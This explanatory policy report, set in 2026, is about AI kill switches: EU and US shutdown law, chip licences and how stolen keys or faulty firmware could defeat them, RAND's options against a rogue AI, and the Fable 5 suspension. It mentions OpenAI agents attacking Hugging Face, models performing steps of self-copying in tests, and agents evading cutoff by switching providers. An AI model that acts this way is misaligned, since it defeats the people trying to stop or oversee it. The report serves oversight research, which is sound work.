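Newsom returned to the subject in September 2026, when he ordered the panel study of emergency shut-offs. The study can't require companies to build anything. His term ends in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide what to do with the results. Wiener won a seat in the House and will leave for Washington at the same time. According to Crowell & Moring, his plans there include federal safety requirements, independently verified standards and fines.

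### The stop button in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires a way to stop high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, assess people's credit or control critical infrastructure. Companies that supply these systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can intervene or interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. None of the American proposals states the safe-state requirement as clearly, and it matters for machines such as robots that lift patients.

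Here the organisation using the system controls the switch and must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Without asking the developer or a government, a bank employee could stop a program that was wrongly rejecting loan applications. But this would only stop that bank's use of the software, which could go on rejecting applications at other banks.

These rules were due to apply to most high-risk uses in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. Regulators can't enforce Article 14 before these dates.

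Article 14 wouldn't have applied to the July attack even without the delay. OpenAI's research model wasn't a high-risk system on the European market, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before a product's release. Separate rules for general-purpose models let the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That power is closer to those in the American bills, but taking a model off the market doesn't necessarily stop its developer from using it internally.

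In the United Kingdom, the government rejected an amendment on AI shutdown from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords.

### Prospects in Congress

Lieu wants the House to pass his bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. On 26 November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. If it doesn't pass by then, it will lapse and he will have to reintroduce it. Republican leaders still decide what reaches the House floor until January, and Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress can't rush AI legislation. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Kennedy, who was more pessimistic, as saying that passing an AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterm elections and probably for the rest of the year.

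The FRONTIER Act faces the same deadline. In September, Obernolte, one of its two sponsors, hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might be ready for a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the other sponsor, Trahan, is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes.

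The original bill and Trahan's version differ partly over state laws. The original would have prevented states from adding their own obligations in areas such as audits and incident reporting, while Trahan's would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum. If that view wins, California could still pass a stricter law after its panel reports.

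The new Congress will be more favourable to the kill-switch bill. Democrats won both chambers in November, and their House members elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. Moran will co-chair a new cross-party group on AI safety. If they reintroduce the bill, Lieu and Moran could also rewrite its exclusion for tests in light of the July attack.

President Donald Trump would still have to sign it. In August he accused Congress of wanting to regulate the AI industry "out of business" (Mint, *Trump accuses Congress of seeking to regulate AI industry ‘out of business’*). In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) reports his claim that only China is happy about the campaign against AI and data centres.

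He also argues that the government already has enormous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*. The export controls on Anthropic's models partly support this, since they took two models offline within weeks of a reported weakness. But they worked as a shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A company that could check nationality might have kept serving American customers, and a rule about foreign access wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from running its own tests.

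Trump has at times sounded less hostile to AI regulation. At a rally in October he said that AI could become "too super" and that people needed to keep an eye on it. 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI* also describes the agreement he signed with technology companies in late September, which calls for internal monitoring, independent audits and board committees. The agreement is voluntary, so it gives the government no power to order a stop. These remarks are about AI regulation in general, and Trump might treat a narrow bill with Republican sponsors differently. But Giella reports that before the elections he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won.

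Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. If every member voted, and all the Democrats supported the bill, an override would need another 11 senators and up to 31 representatives from the president's party.

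## Switches in chips, and an AI that nobody can locate

A shutdown law works only if a company receives the order and obeys it. A switch inside the chips would still work if the company refused. It would help less if nobody knew which machines an AI system was using. For that case, RAND has studied measures as drastic as shutting down the internet.

### A chip that needs permission to run

Mark Nitzberg told Hall that his keep-alive signal, which every data-centre chip would have to receive once a minute, would come from "the authorities". In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a similar "operating license" without which a chip wouldn't run, according to Axios.

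Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, works out the details of such a licence:

1. The chip's owner sends the chip's identity number to a regulator, which decides whether the owner may use it.
2. The regulator writes a licence, a small file that names the chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work). It signs the file with a secret key.
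3. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. It also checks that the licence names this chip and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
4. The chip records the serial number and starts work, counting down the cycles.
5. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it doesn't find one, it refuses to compute.

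The regulator therefore stops a chip by declining to send its next licence. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. On a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second, that lasts

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 667,000 seconds,

or nearly eight days. A dangerous system could keep running for all that time, and for longer if the owner had saved up licences. Petrie would let owners store a few, to avoid interruptions, but suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

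If the network failed, Nitzberg's chips would stop within about a minute of losing contact with the authority, while Petrie's would carry on until their licences ran out. Petrie's chips wouldn't need a network connection, since the owner could request licences by email and load them by hand. A longer licence protects honest users from outages, but it also lets a dangerous system run for longer.

Existing chips would probably need long licences. A chip has to remember permanently which licences it has used, or its owner could use the same one forever, and Petrie estimates that the secure memory may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If a chip has 100, uses up one per licence and stays in service for five years, each licence must last

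5 × 365 ÷ 100 ≈ 18 days.

A message every minute would use up 2.6 million bits over the same period. Petrie offers another method that needs no such memory. The chip generates a random number, and the regulator signs a reply containing that number. An old reply won't match a new number, so nobody can reuse it. But the chip needs a fresh reply each time, so Nitzberg's scheme would require a connection that almost never fails.

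### Old chips and new ones

Petrie thought that, within about a year, a firmware update could add licences to chips already in use. Such an update changes the basic software inside a chip. The chip would have to reject altered firmware and block a return to older versions that lack the licence check. Nvidia's public documents suggest that its H100 chip has the necessary security features.

Owners would also have to install the update. A government could order them to, or make it a condition of buying more chips, and the manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty. These measures would have little effect on smugglers, who have no warranty and get their chips without government permission.

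Nvidia restricted its own products in this way in 2021, when it limited how fast some graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency. It then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one of the cards. Petrie thinks licences would probably be simpler than the mining limit, because the chip wouldn't have to detect what kind of job it was running, but warns of the same kind of mistake. If the manufacturer signs one faulty version of the firmware, any chip that can still load that version can keep using it.

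Someone with good equipment and enough time could also tamper with the chip itself. To counter this, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the later design mentioned at the start, proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each new chip. Each block would check for permission separately and stop some essential part of the chip's work if it didn't have it. An attacker would have to defeat all the blocks without damaging the chip.

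The blocks would take up little room. Ten thousand of them, with up to 40,000 transistors each, would use at most 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. But a faulty block could stop a healthy chip. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of doing this in a year, about 1% of chips would be stopped each year, or 1,000 in a data centre with 100,000. Operators of data centres that size already replace broken chips regularly, so this might be tolerable.

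The wait is a bigger problem, because a switch that Congress ordered today would not affect most of the chips already running. Petrie expected hardware versions to take two to four years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical, and notes that new AI chips take further years to replace old ones.

### A stolen key, or a silent regulator

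A thief who stole the regulator's secret key could sign licences for himself and keep chips running when the regulator needed them off, though he couldn't use the key to switch chips off. The regulator would then have to put a new public key on every chip, and new licences wouldn't work for honest owners who missed the update.

An attacker could halt every chip without a key by blocking Nitzberg's signals, and an ordinary fault could do the same. If the service that sends the signals worked 99.99% of the time, it would still be down for about 53 minutes a year (0.0001 × 525,600 minutes), and any failure lasting more than a minute could stop every chip that depended on it. The design is fail-safe for each chip, but it creates a new way for a country's hospitals and banks to fail at the same time.

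Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. This would make the keys harder to abuse but an accidental shutdown more likely. With nine regulators, a thief would need six keys, and any four regulators could stop all the chips by refusing to sign or by being offline at the same time.

A milder penalty would reduce the damage from a mistake. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one option, in which a chip whose licence had expired would run at reduced capacity instead of shutting down. A hospital might manage with slow chips for a day, but a rogue agent might too, so a regulator would want to be able to choose between slowing a chip and stopping it.

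### Nvidia's refusal

Nvidia, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, rejected the idea in August 2025. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its graphics processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He listed some of their uses, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) quotes his warning that such controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

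Reber was partly addressing customers in China. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that a Chinese regulator had recently summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its chips. Buyers who suspect a hidden American switch despite Nvidia's denials would be unlikely to trust a chip that openly needed the US government's permission to run. They could buy Chinese chips instead, which the American switch couldn't stop.

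His argument works best against secret controls. He objects to switches that disable a chip without its user's knowledge or consent, but a licence can be written into the contract for the buyer to accept or refuse. A law could also cover only large AI data centres and leave CT scanners alone. The security objection is harder to answer, because attackers could still target a switch that has been made public. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reassure its Chinese customers. Petrie, however, thought manufacturers might accept licences if these let them sell chips that export controls would otherwise block.

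OpenAI buys a very large number of these chips, and its head of hardware, Richard Ho, wants switches in them. Dataconomy's *OpenAI hardware chief calls for kill switches to counter devious AI models* (2025) reports that he proposed real-time kill switches in AI clusters, along with monitoring for abnormal behaviour. His position contradicts Nvidia's less directly than it seems to, because an operator that can stop its own cluster has no reason to fear the switch, whereas a foreign buyer has to worry about somebody else using it.

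One possible compromise is to let the buyer share control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a security processor in a tamper-proof case, and the chip's owner or a quorum of states could set its rules. A Chinese company might accept a switch that also needed Beijing's approval. But the United States would then need that approval to stop a system in China during a crisis.

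The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) describes a narrower restriction, called a fixed set, as less controversial. Exported chips would work only in small groups, so a buyer couldn't combine them into a supercomputer. A fixed set wouldn't need regular messages that could be interrupted, but it also couldn't stop a system already running on a permitted group.

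### What Congress is close to requiring

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where advanced American chips are, but not a way to turn them off. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, explains that manufacturers could rely on inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips. The signals would be the hardest to cheat.

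Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one such method. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most

10 × 200 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away.

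A chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur but is in Beijing, about 4,350 kilometres away, would take at least about 43 milliseconds to answer a server in Malaysia. As long as the proof of identity is sound, nothing can make a chip seem closer than it is, though a slow connection can make it seem further away.

Chip makers opposed the bill. In March 2026, their trade association called its requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the sponsors, says Nvidia representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do what the bill requires. Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the location feature could weaken the chips' security. That risk is real, but a flaw in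 a feature that only reports a chip's location should do less harm than a flaw in one that can shut the chip down.

Smuggling cases helped the bill more than worries about AI did. A House committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By November the Senate had added the bill to its version of the annual defence act, but the White House hadn't endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

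In early December, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to include the measure in the final defence package. Congress has not yet passed the package, but Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that this greatly improves the measure's chances, since Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

Nvidia has already moved some way towards what the bill would require. On 30 November it said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool now covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors.

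Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require licences to operate advanced chips and make each chip verify its licence before connecting. That would come close to Petrie's scheme. Until then, the government may know which building a chip is in but still have to ask someone there to shut it down. It also won't know what the chip is running, which matters more when the target is one agent among millions of ordinary programs.

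### When the agent can change models

Cutting off one company's model may not stop an agent, because its harness can call another model. In the Arizona Daily Star, Thinh Nguyen, the Florida law professor, describes switching from OpenAI to Anthropic, then to a model on a private cloud, and finally to a Chinese model if no American one is available.

Suppose an agent can use five companies' models, and each company has a 90% chance of noticing it and cutting it off within an hour. If those chances are independent, all five companies succeed only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the rest of the time the agent still has at least one working model. The companies would do much better if they warned each other, because a company that knows what to look for doesn't have to discover the problem by itself.

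The agent does need an account with each company, and somebody usually pays for it. The account and the network address behind its requests may be the best clues to where the harness is running. If a company blocks the account immediately, it could lose the chance to trace the agent, but waiting lets the agent keep working. An hour's delay may be worth it if the agent is sending spam, but if it is attacking a hospital, the company should probably block the account first and investigate afterwards.

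### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

An open-weight model removes even these clues, because a user can run it without an account. Once someone has downloaded the weights, they can run the model offline, copy it or train it further without the developer's help. The developer can take down the download page and withdraw permission to use the model, but neither step deletes the copies people already have.

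Recalling a dangerous AI model is harder than recalling a dangerous car. Car makers have records of who bought their cars, but developers often have no list of the people who downloaded a model, and any of those people may have passed on copies. The developer may not even hear of an incident because, as RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* points out, people can use and modify these models with little or no monitoring.

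Large models still need large machines. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so holding it requires at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The owner of those chips, or the company that supplies their power, could therefore stop the model even if its developer can't. Small models run on a laptop, and there may be no practical way to stop every copy.

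People make nearly all of these copies, but an AI system might also try to copy itself. Evaluations suggest that, in controlled tests, leading models can carry out many of the steps needed to do so. That falls far short of surviving on machines whose owners are trying to remove them.

### RAND's plans for the worst case

If an AI system spread across the world, officials would first have to work out what they were dealing with. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants advised the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to the full report from RAND, participants learned who was responsible only after about a week of game time. The designers chose that delay, but it was realistic, since in July 2026 OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to connect it with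 its own agents.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025; RAND perspective PEA4361-1) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice. It assumes that the AI is or soon will be running all over the world, and that it threatens large numbers of people or the survival of the government. None of the incidents of 2026 came close to that scenario. The paper leaves out local measures such as cutting a data centre's power.

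### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would be meant to keep the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer examines three ways to do it.

One way to shut down most of the internet is to interfere with routing, the system by which networks tell each other where to send data. If all the largest network companies withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the United States would have to control nearly all of these companies at the same time, and most of them are probably outside the country. A capable AI might also find routes through smaller networks.

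Vermeer thinks the domain name system may be easier to shut down. It translates website names into numerical addresses, and its top level consists of 13 root servers, with nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Twelve organisations run them, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all 12 stopped, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, as stored copies of the addresses expired. People would struggle to use the internet without names, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

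The last method is to disconnect the cables. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still carry some of it. Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown impossible on any useful timescale.

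Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. Existing copies would keep running, and people would have to find and delete them without using the internet to organise the search. The shutdown would also disrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control and the control systems of power and water companies. Vermeer expects massive economic harm and significant harm to people's wellbeing unless countries had prepared.

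Chips like Nitzberg's would change this calculation. If the internet were shut down, they would stop receiving their keep-alive signals and turn off within a minute, which would also halt the copies of the AI running on them. The computers that people were using to fight the AI would turn off too, unless the authorities had another way to send them the signals.

### Disabling electronics from space

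A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse. The pulse causes voltage surges in wires and circuits on the ground, which can disrupt or destroy electronic devices. In principle, the United States could use many such explosions to damage the machines and power grids that a rogue AI depends on.

It would need a great many. A single explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take

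15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions,

with pauses between them while the atmosphere recovered.

Nobody knows how much damage this would do to computers, and Vermeer sees no practical way to find out without setting off a real pulse. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the field to about a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centres tend to be solid buildings. Power lines are easier to damage because long wires pick up more of the pulse, so the towns around a data centre could lose electricity while its own generators kept the AI running.

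Other nuclear powers would see missiles launching, could not know that the target was an AI, and might fire back. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and that cutting the power would probably be better where officials can identify specific targets. That seems right, because to justify the pulse, officials would have to be confident that it would harm the AI more than it harmed the people fighting it, and they would have almost no evidence for that.

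### Sending AI to hunt AI

The remaining option is to release other AI programs, and Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for copies of the rogue AI and remove them.

Either kind would have to break into computers and stay there. A hunter would also have to defeat an opponent that adapts, while remaining under human control. Vermeer suspects that it may not be able to do both, since restrictions that keep it safe might make it too weak to win. But a government could give the hunter whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power wherever it could.

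He rates this approach as more likely to work than the others, but highly speculative. If the digital vermin stayed under control, they would do less physical damage than a pulse and less social damage than an internet shutdown. If they didn't, there would be two rogue AI systems. Designers could build in a kill switch for use after the crisis, but the original rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

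Since Vermeer wrote, OpenAI's incidents have shown that AI agents can break into computers. But a government that released a hunter AI across the whole internet would need much better control over it than OpenAI had over agents on its own servers.

Vermeer suggests that officials could combine the options, for example by sending the hunters first, then shutting down parts of the internet, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. The order matters because the hunters can't reach infected machines through a network that no longer works. He doesn't claim that the combination would be enough, and concludes that the available tools are unlikely to be reliable, so governments should prevent this situation and coordinate their plans beforehand.

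### MIRI's case for preparing a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has warned about superintelligent AI for many years, draws the more radical conclusion that governments should build an international "off switch" before there is a rogue system to stop. MIRI's Malo Bourgon told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the term can mislead. He used it to mean the technical, legal and institutional ability to restrict the development and use of the most powerful systems, and said that having this ability wouldn't mean shutting down all AI.

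MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains the reasoning by comparing four possible futures. In the first, governments leave AI development largely alone, as they do now. In the second, the United States races to build advanced AI and control it alone. In the third, countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. The *Summary* finds the risk of catastrophe unacceptably high in all three. In the fourth, countries build the off switch and then probably use it to halt work on the most advanced AI for a long time.

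A coordinated halt would rely heavily on chips, because training the largest models takes enormous numbers of them in places that inspectors can find. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sets out the measures that would make such a halt possible. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes chip licences as a "pause button" that an international body could use even after countries had bought the chips. For instance, chips would lose their licences if a government moved them somewhere forbidden.

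MIRI has also drafted a treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). The treaty would limit the scale of AI training, ban research that advances towards superintelligence, and verify that countries comply. Scher and colleagues think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but admit that better methods could undermine it and that the political will doesn't exist.

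Better methods could quickly undermine the treaty. Suppose that each year researchers halve the computing needed for a given level of ability. After three years, a developer could build a forbidden system with an eighth of the chips, possibly few enough to hide. The treaty's limits would have to keep falling, which is why it restricts research as well as training. Restrictions on research are much harder to verify, because people can develop new ideas without a data centre.

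MIRI's case for preparation is easier to accept than its case for a long halt. Governments could respond much faster to a system like the one Vermeer imagines if they had already agreed who could order a stop and kept a list of large data centres and the people who run them. These preparations would be useful even if governments never halted anything. A long halt makes sense only if the danger is as great as MIRI believes, and Thorstad's criticisms show that much of the argument for that level of danger is still unsettled.

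An off switch of this kind would also give whoever controlled it power over most of the world's advanced computing. A government could use it against a rival's economy, or threaten to. MIRI would address this by putting the switch under an international agreement, but many countries would take longer to act together than one would, and any country that suspects the others of cheating has a reason to keep some unlicensed chips.

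## What it costs to switch an AI off, and who bears it

In June 2026, export controls led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within hours. Neither model had escaped anyone's control, and people still disagree about whether the danger justified the shutdown and whether officials had an honest reason for ordering it.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, which in practice meant cutting off everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it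 sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports what each side said afterwards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior AI adviser, said the bypass Amazon's researchers had found could help make a working cyberweapon. He said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had revealed only a few minor weaknesses that were already known.

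Later tests, which Anthropic ran itself, favour its account. In one case, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models tested could do the same, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of those models were on public sale, so outsiders could check this claim. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders also argued in an open letter that Fable 5 wasn't uniquely dangerous, according to the Atlantic Council.

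*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nearly 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. It blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

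Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout, so customers could switch to it or to another company's models. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many did, or on what the interruption cost them. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so probably few customers depended on it, though some had already connected it to their own software. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for every internal tool that used either model, since some tools automatically adopt the newest model. According to War on the Rocks, a customer, Legion LegalTech, filed the first lawsuit against the order on 23 June.

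An accidental outage at OpenAI is better documented. On 11 December 2024, engineers installed new monitoring software that overloaded the systems controlling OpenAI's servers. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT and its other services began to fail at 3:16 p.m. Pacific time and didn't fully recover until 7:38, more than four hours later. The company had recently reported 300 million weekly users. The engineers found the cause within minutes, but the overload had locked them out of the controls they needed to remove the software. Fable 5 was offline about 100 times as long, but its users could switch to an older model.

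### Why a company might not use its switch

Vermeer told Hall that companies have an incentive not to use a kill switch, because a shutdown has competitive and operational costs. An invented example shows how this can lead to a bad decision. Suppose an alert has a 2% chance of being real. If it is real and the service keeps running, the damage will be $5 billion, of which the company will pay $500 million. A one-day stop costs the company $30 million in lost business and its customers another $40 million.

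For everyone together, stopping avoids an expected loss of

0.02 × $5 billion = $100 million,

which is more than the $70 million that the stop costs. But the company itself avoids only

0.02 × $500 million = $10 million,

and loses $30 million. It will therefore keep the service running unless the chance that the alert is real exceeds 6% ($30 million ÷ $500 million). For everyone together, the threshold is 1.4%.

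Making the company pay for more of the damage would lower its threshold. If it had to pay half, it would stop at 1.2%, which is slightly too readily, because it still ignores its customers' $40 million. That error seems more tolerable, though it might not be for a hospital among those customers.

An official who orders a stop has different incentives. He may be blamed if an attack happens, but he doesn't lose the sales or the service. If he considers only the possible attack, he will order a stop even when the alert has only a 0.1% chance of being real, although the stop costs everyone combined $70 million and prevents an expected $5 million of damage. The order of 12 June could be an example. But the government had some reason to end the suspension quickly, because a long ban, as Rozenshtein notes, could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry.

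A company that stops its own product also risks losing customers to a competitor for good. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that the risk of another shutdown by the government could have interfered with the sale. The danger may also continue if customers switch to another model. If Anthropic's tests were right, anyone who wanted to find those weaknesses could have used GPT-5.5 while Fable 5 was offline.

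Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has suggested making kill switches mandatory. Every developer would then have to build one, which would remove some of the competitive disadvantage of doing so. A mandate would do less to reduce the disadvantage of using one, because a fault usually affects one company's model while its competitors' models stay on sale.

Developers sometimes fail to stop an AI system even when they have no sales to lose. OpenAI's agents had no customers in the summer of 2026, yet staff let a suspicious run continue on 27 June and resumed the tests on 7 July. Stopping research means losing time and computing, and staff may give that loss more weight than a danger they don't yet understand.

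### Customers who can't do without the service

A large company can pay for several models, while a small one often builds everything on a single provider. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes Darren Guccione, head of the security company Keeper Security, as saying this leaves smaller companies more exposed to a shutdown. It also cites a Kiteworks survey in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down a running AI agent. Kiteworks sells security products, so it benefits from a high figure. But if most customers can't stop one misbehaving agent themselves, they will have to ask the provider, who may only be able to stop it by suspending the whole account.

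In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Researchers later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could examine, or about a third. The software that failed wasn't an AI system, but a hospital that relied on one AI model to sort urgent scans from routine ones would also be vulnerable to a sudden shutdown. Its radiologists could read the scans without the model, but they might not get to the urgent ones in time.

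A stop can also take tools away from the people dealing with the danger. The think tank CEPA argues that the Fable 5 order, which was meant to prevent cyberattacks, hurt the people who defend against them. Mythos 5's users were such defenders, and they lost access to it for two weeks. The Spectator Australia's *America’s Anthropic blackout won’t make the world safer* (2026) complains that users abroad, such as a developer in Tokyo and a company in Berlin, lost access because of a decision in Washington, where they have no vote.

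### Smaller stops and fallback systems

A partial stop disrupts users less than a full shutdown. The House bill would have the government consider requiring intermediate steps, such as disabling one capability. Anthropic's new classifier already does something similar. It blocks one technique and passes the request to another model, so the customer usually still gets an answer.

Anthropic cut off all its users within hours, but reviewing the evidence and building and testing the classifier took about two weeks. A narrow stop is quick only if somebody has prepared it, and nobody can prepare one for every fault. So in an emergency, an operator may have to stop the whole service first and restore most of it once engineers have isolated the fault. If Anthropic and the government had agreed on that sequence beforehand, they might have restored ordinary coding within a day or two and kept only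 cybersecurity work offline.

Customers can protect themselves by keeping a second model ready, but this costs a small company more relative to what it saves. Suppose a small company spends $10,000 a year on testing a fallback and would lose $5,000 a day without its usual model. A 19-day stop would cost it $95,000, so the fallback is worth the money only if the chance of such a stop is above about 10% a year. For a company that has the same testing costs but would lose $50,000 a day, the threshold is about 1%.

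The fallback also has to be different enough from the original that the two are unlikely to fail together. A customer who planned to switch from Fable 5 to Mythos 5 would have lost both, because the government was worried about the model they shared. The National Law Review recommended checking fallback settings for this reason. Even models from different companies could both fail if they ran in the same cloud data centre.

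Even a good fallback needs time to take over. If a hospital needs ten minutes to move to its second system, the dangerous model keeps running for those ten minutes. To switch immediately, the hospital has to keep the second system running and pay for both all the time. That may be worthwhile for sorting urgent scans, but hardly for writing appointment letters.

Some customers want the right to keep a system running. *Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that the US government must be able to stop its most important AI systems, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one, and keep operating if it falls out with the supplier. This would protect soldiers from a company that cut them off in the middle of a mission. But if the supplier can't switch off a frozen copy, it also can't recall that copy if it discovers a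 dangerous fault.

### Using the switch against rivals and critics

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) warns that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified. The Fable 5 order in June left similar questions open. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the department had then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". The digital-rights group EFF argues that the order was a further punishment and had little to do with security. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cybersecurity abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

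There is also evidence that the order was not revenge. The warning came from Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and had no obvious wish to harm it. A White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate, and the government withdrew it within three weeks. *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, by thezvi, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who couldn't tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or was extremely hawkish about national security. Without the government's reasons, outsiders can't tell a justified order from an act of revenge, so secrecy harms honest officials too.

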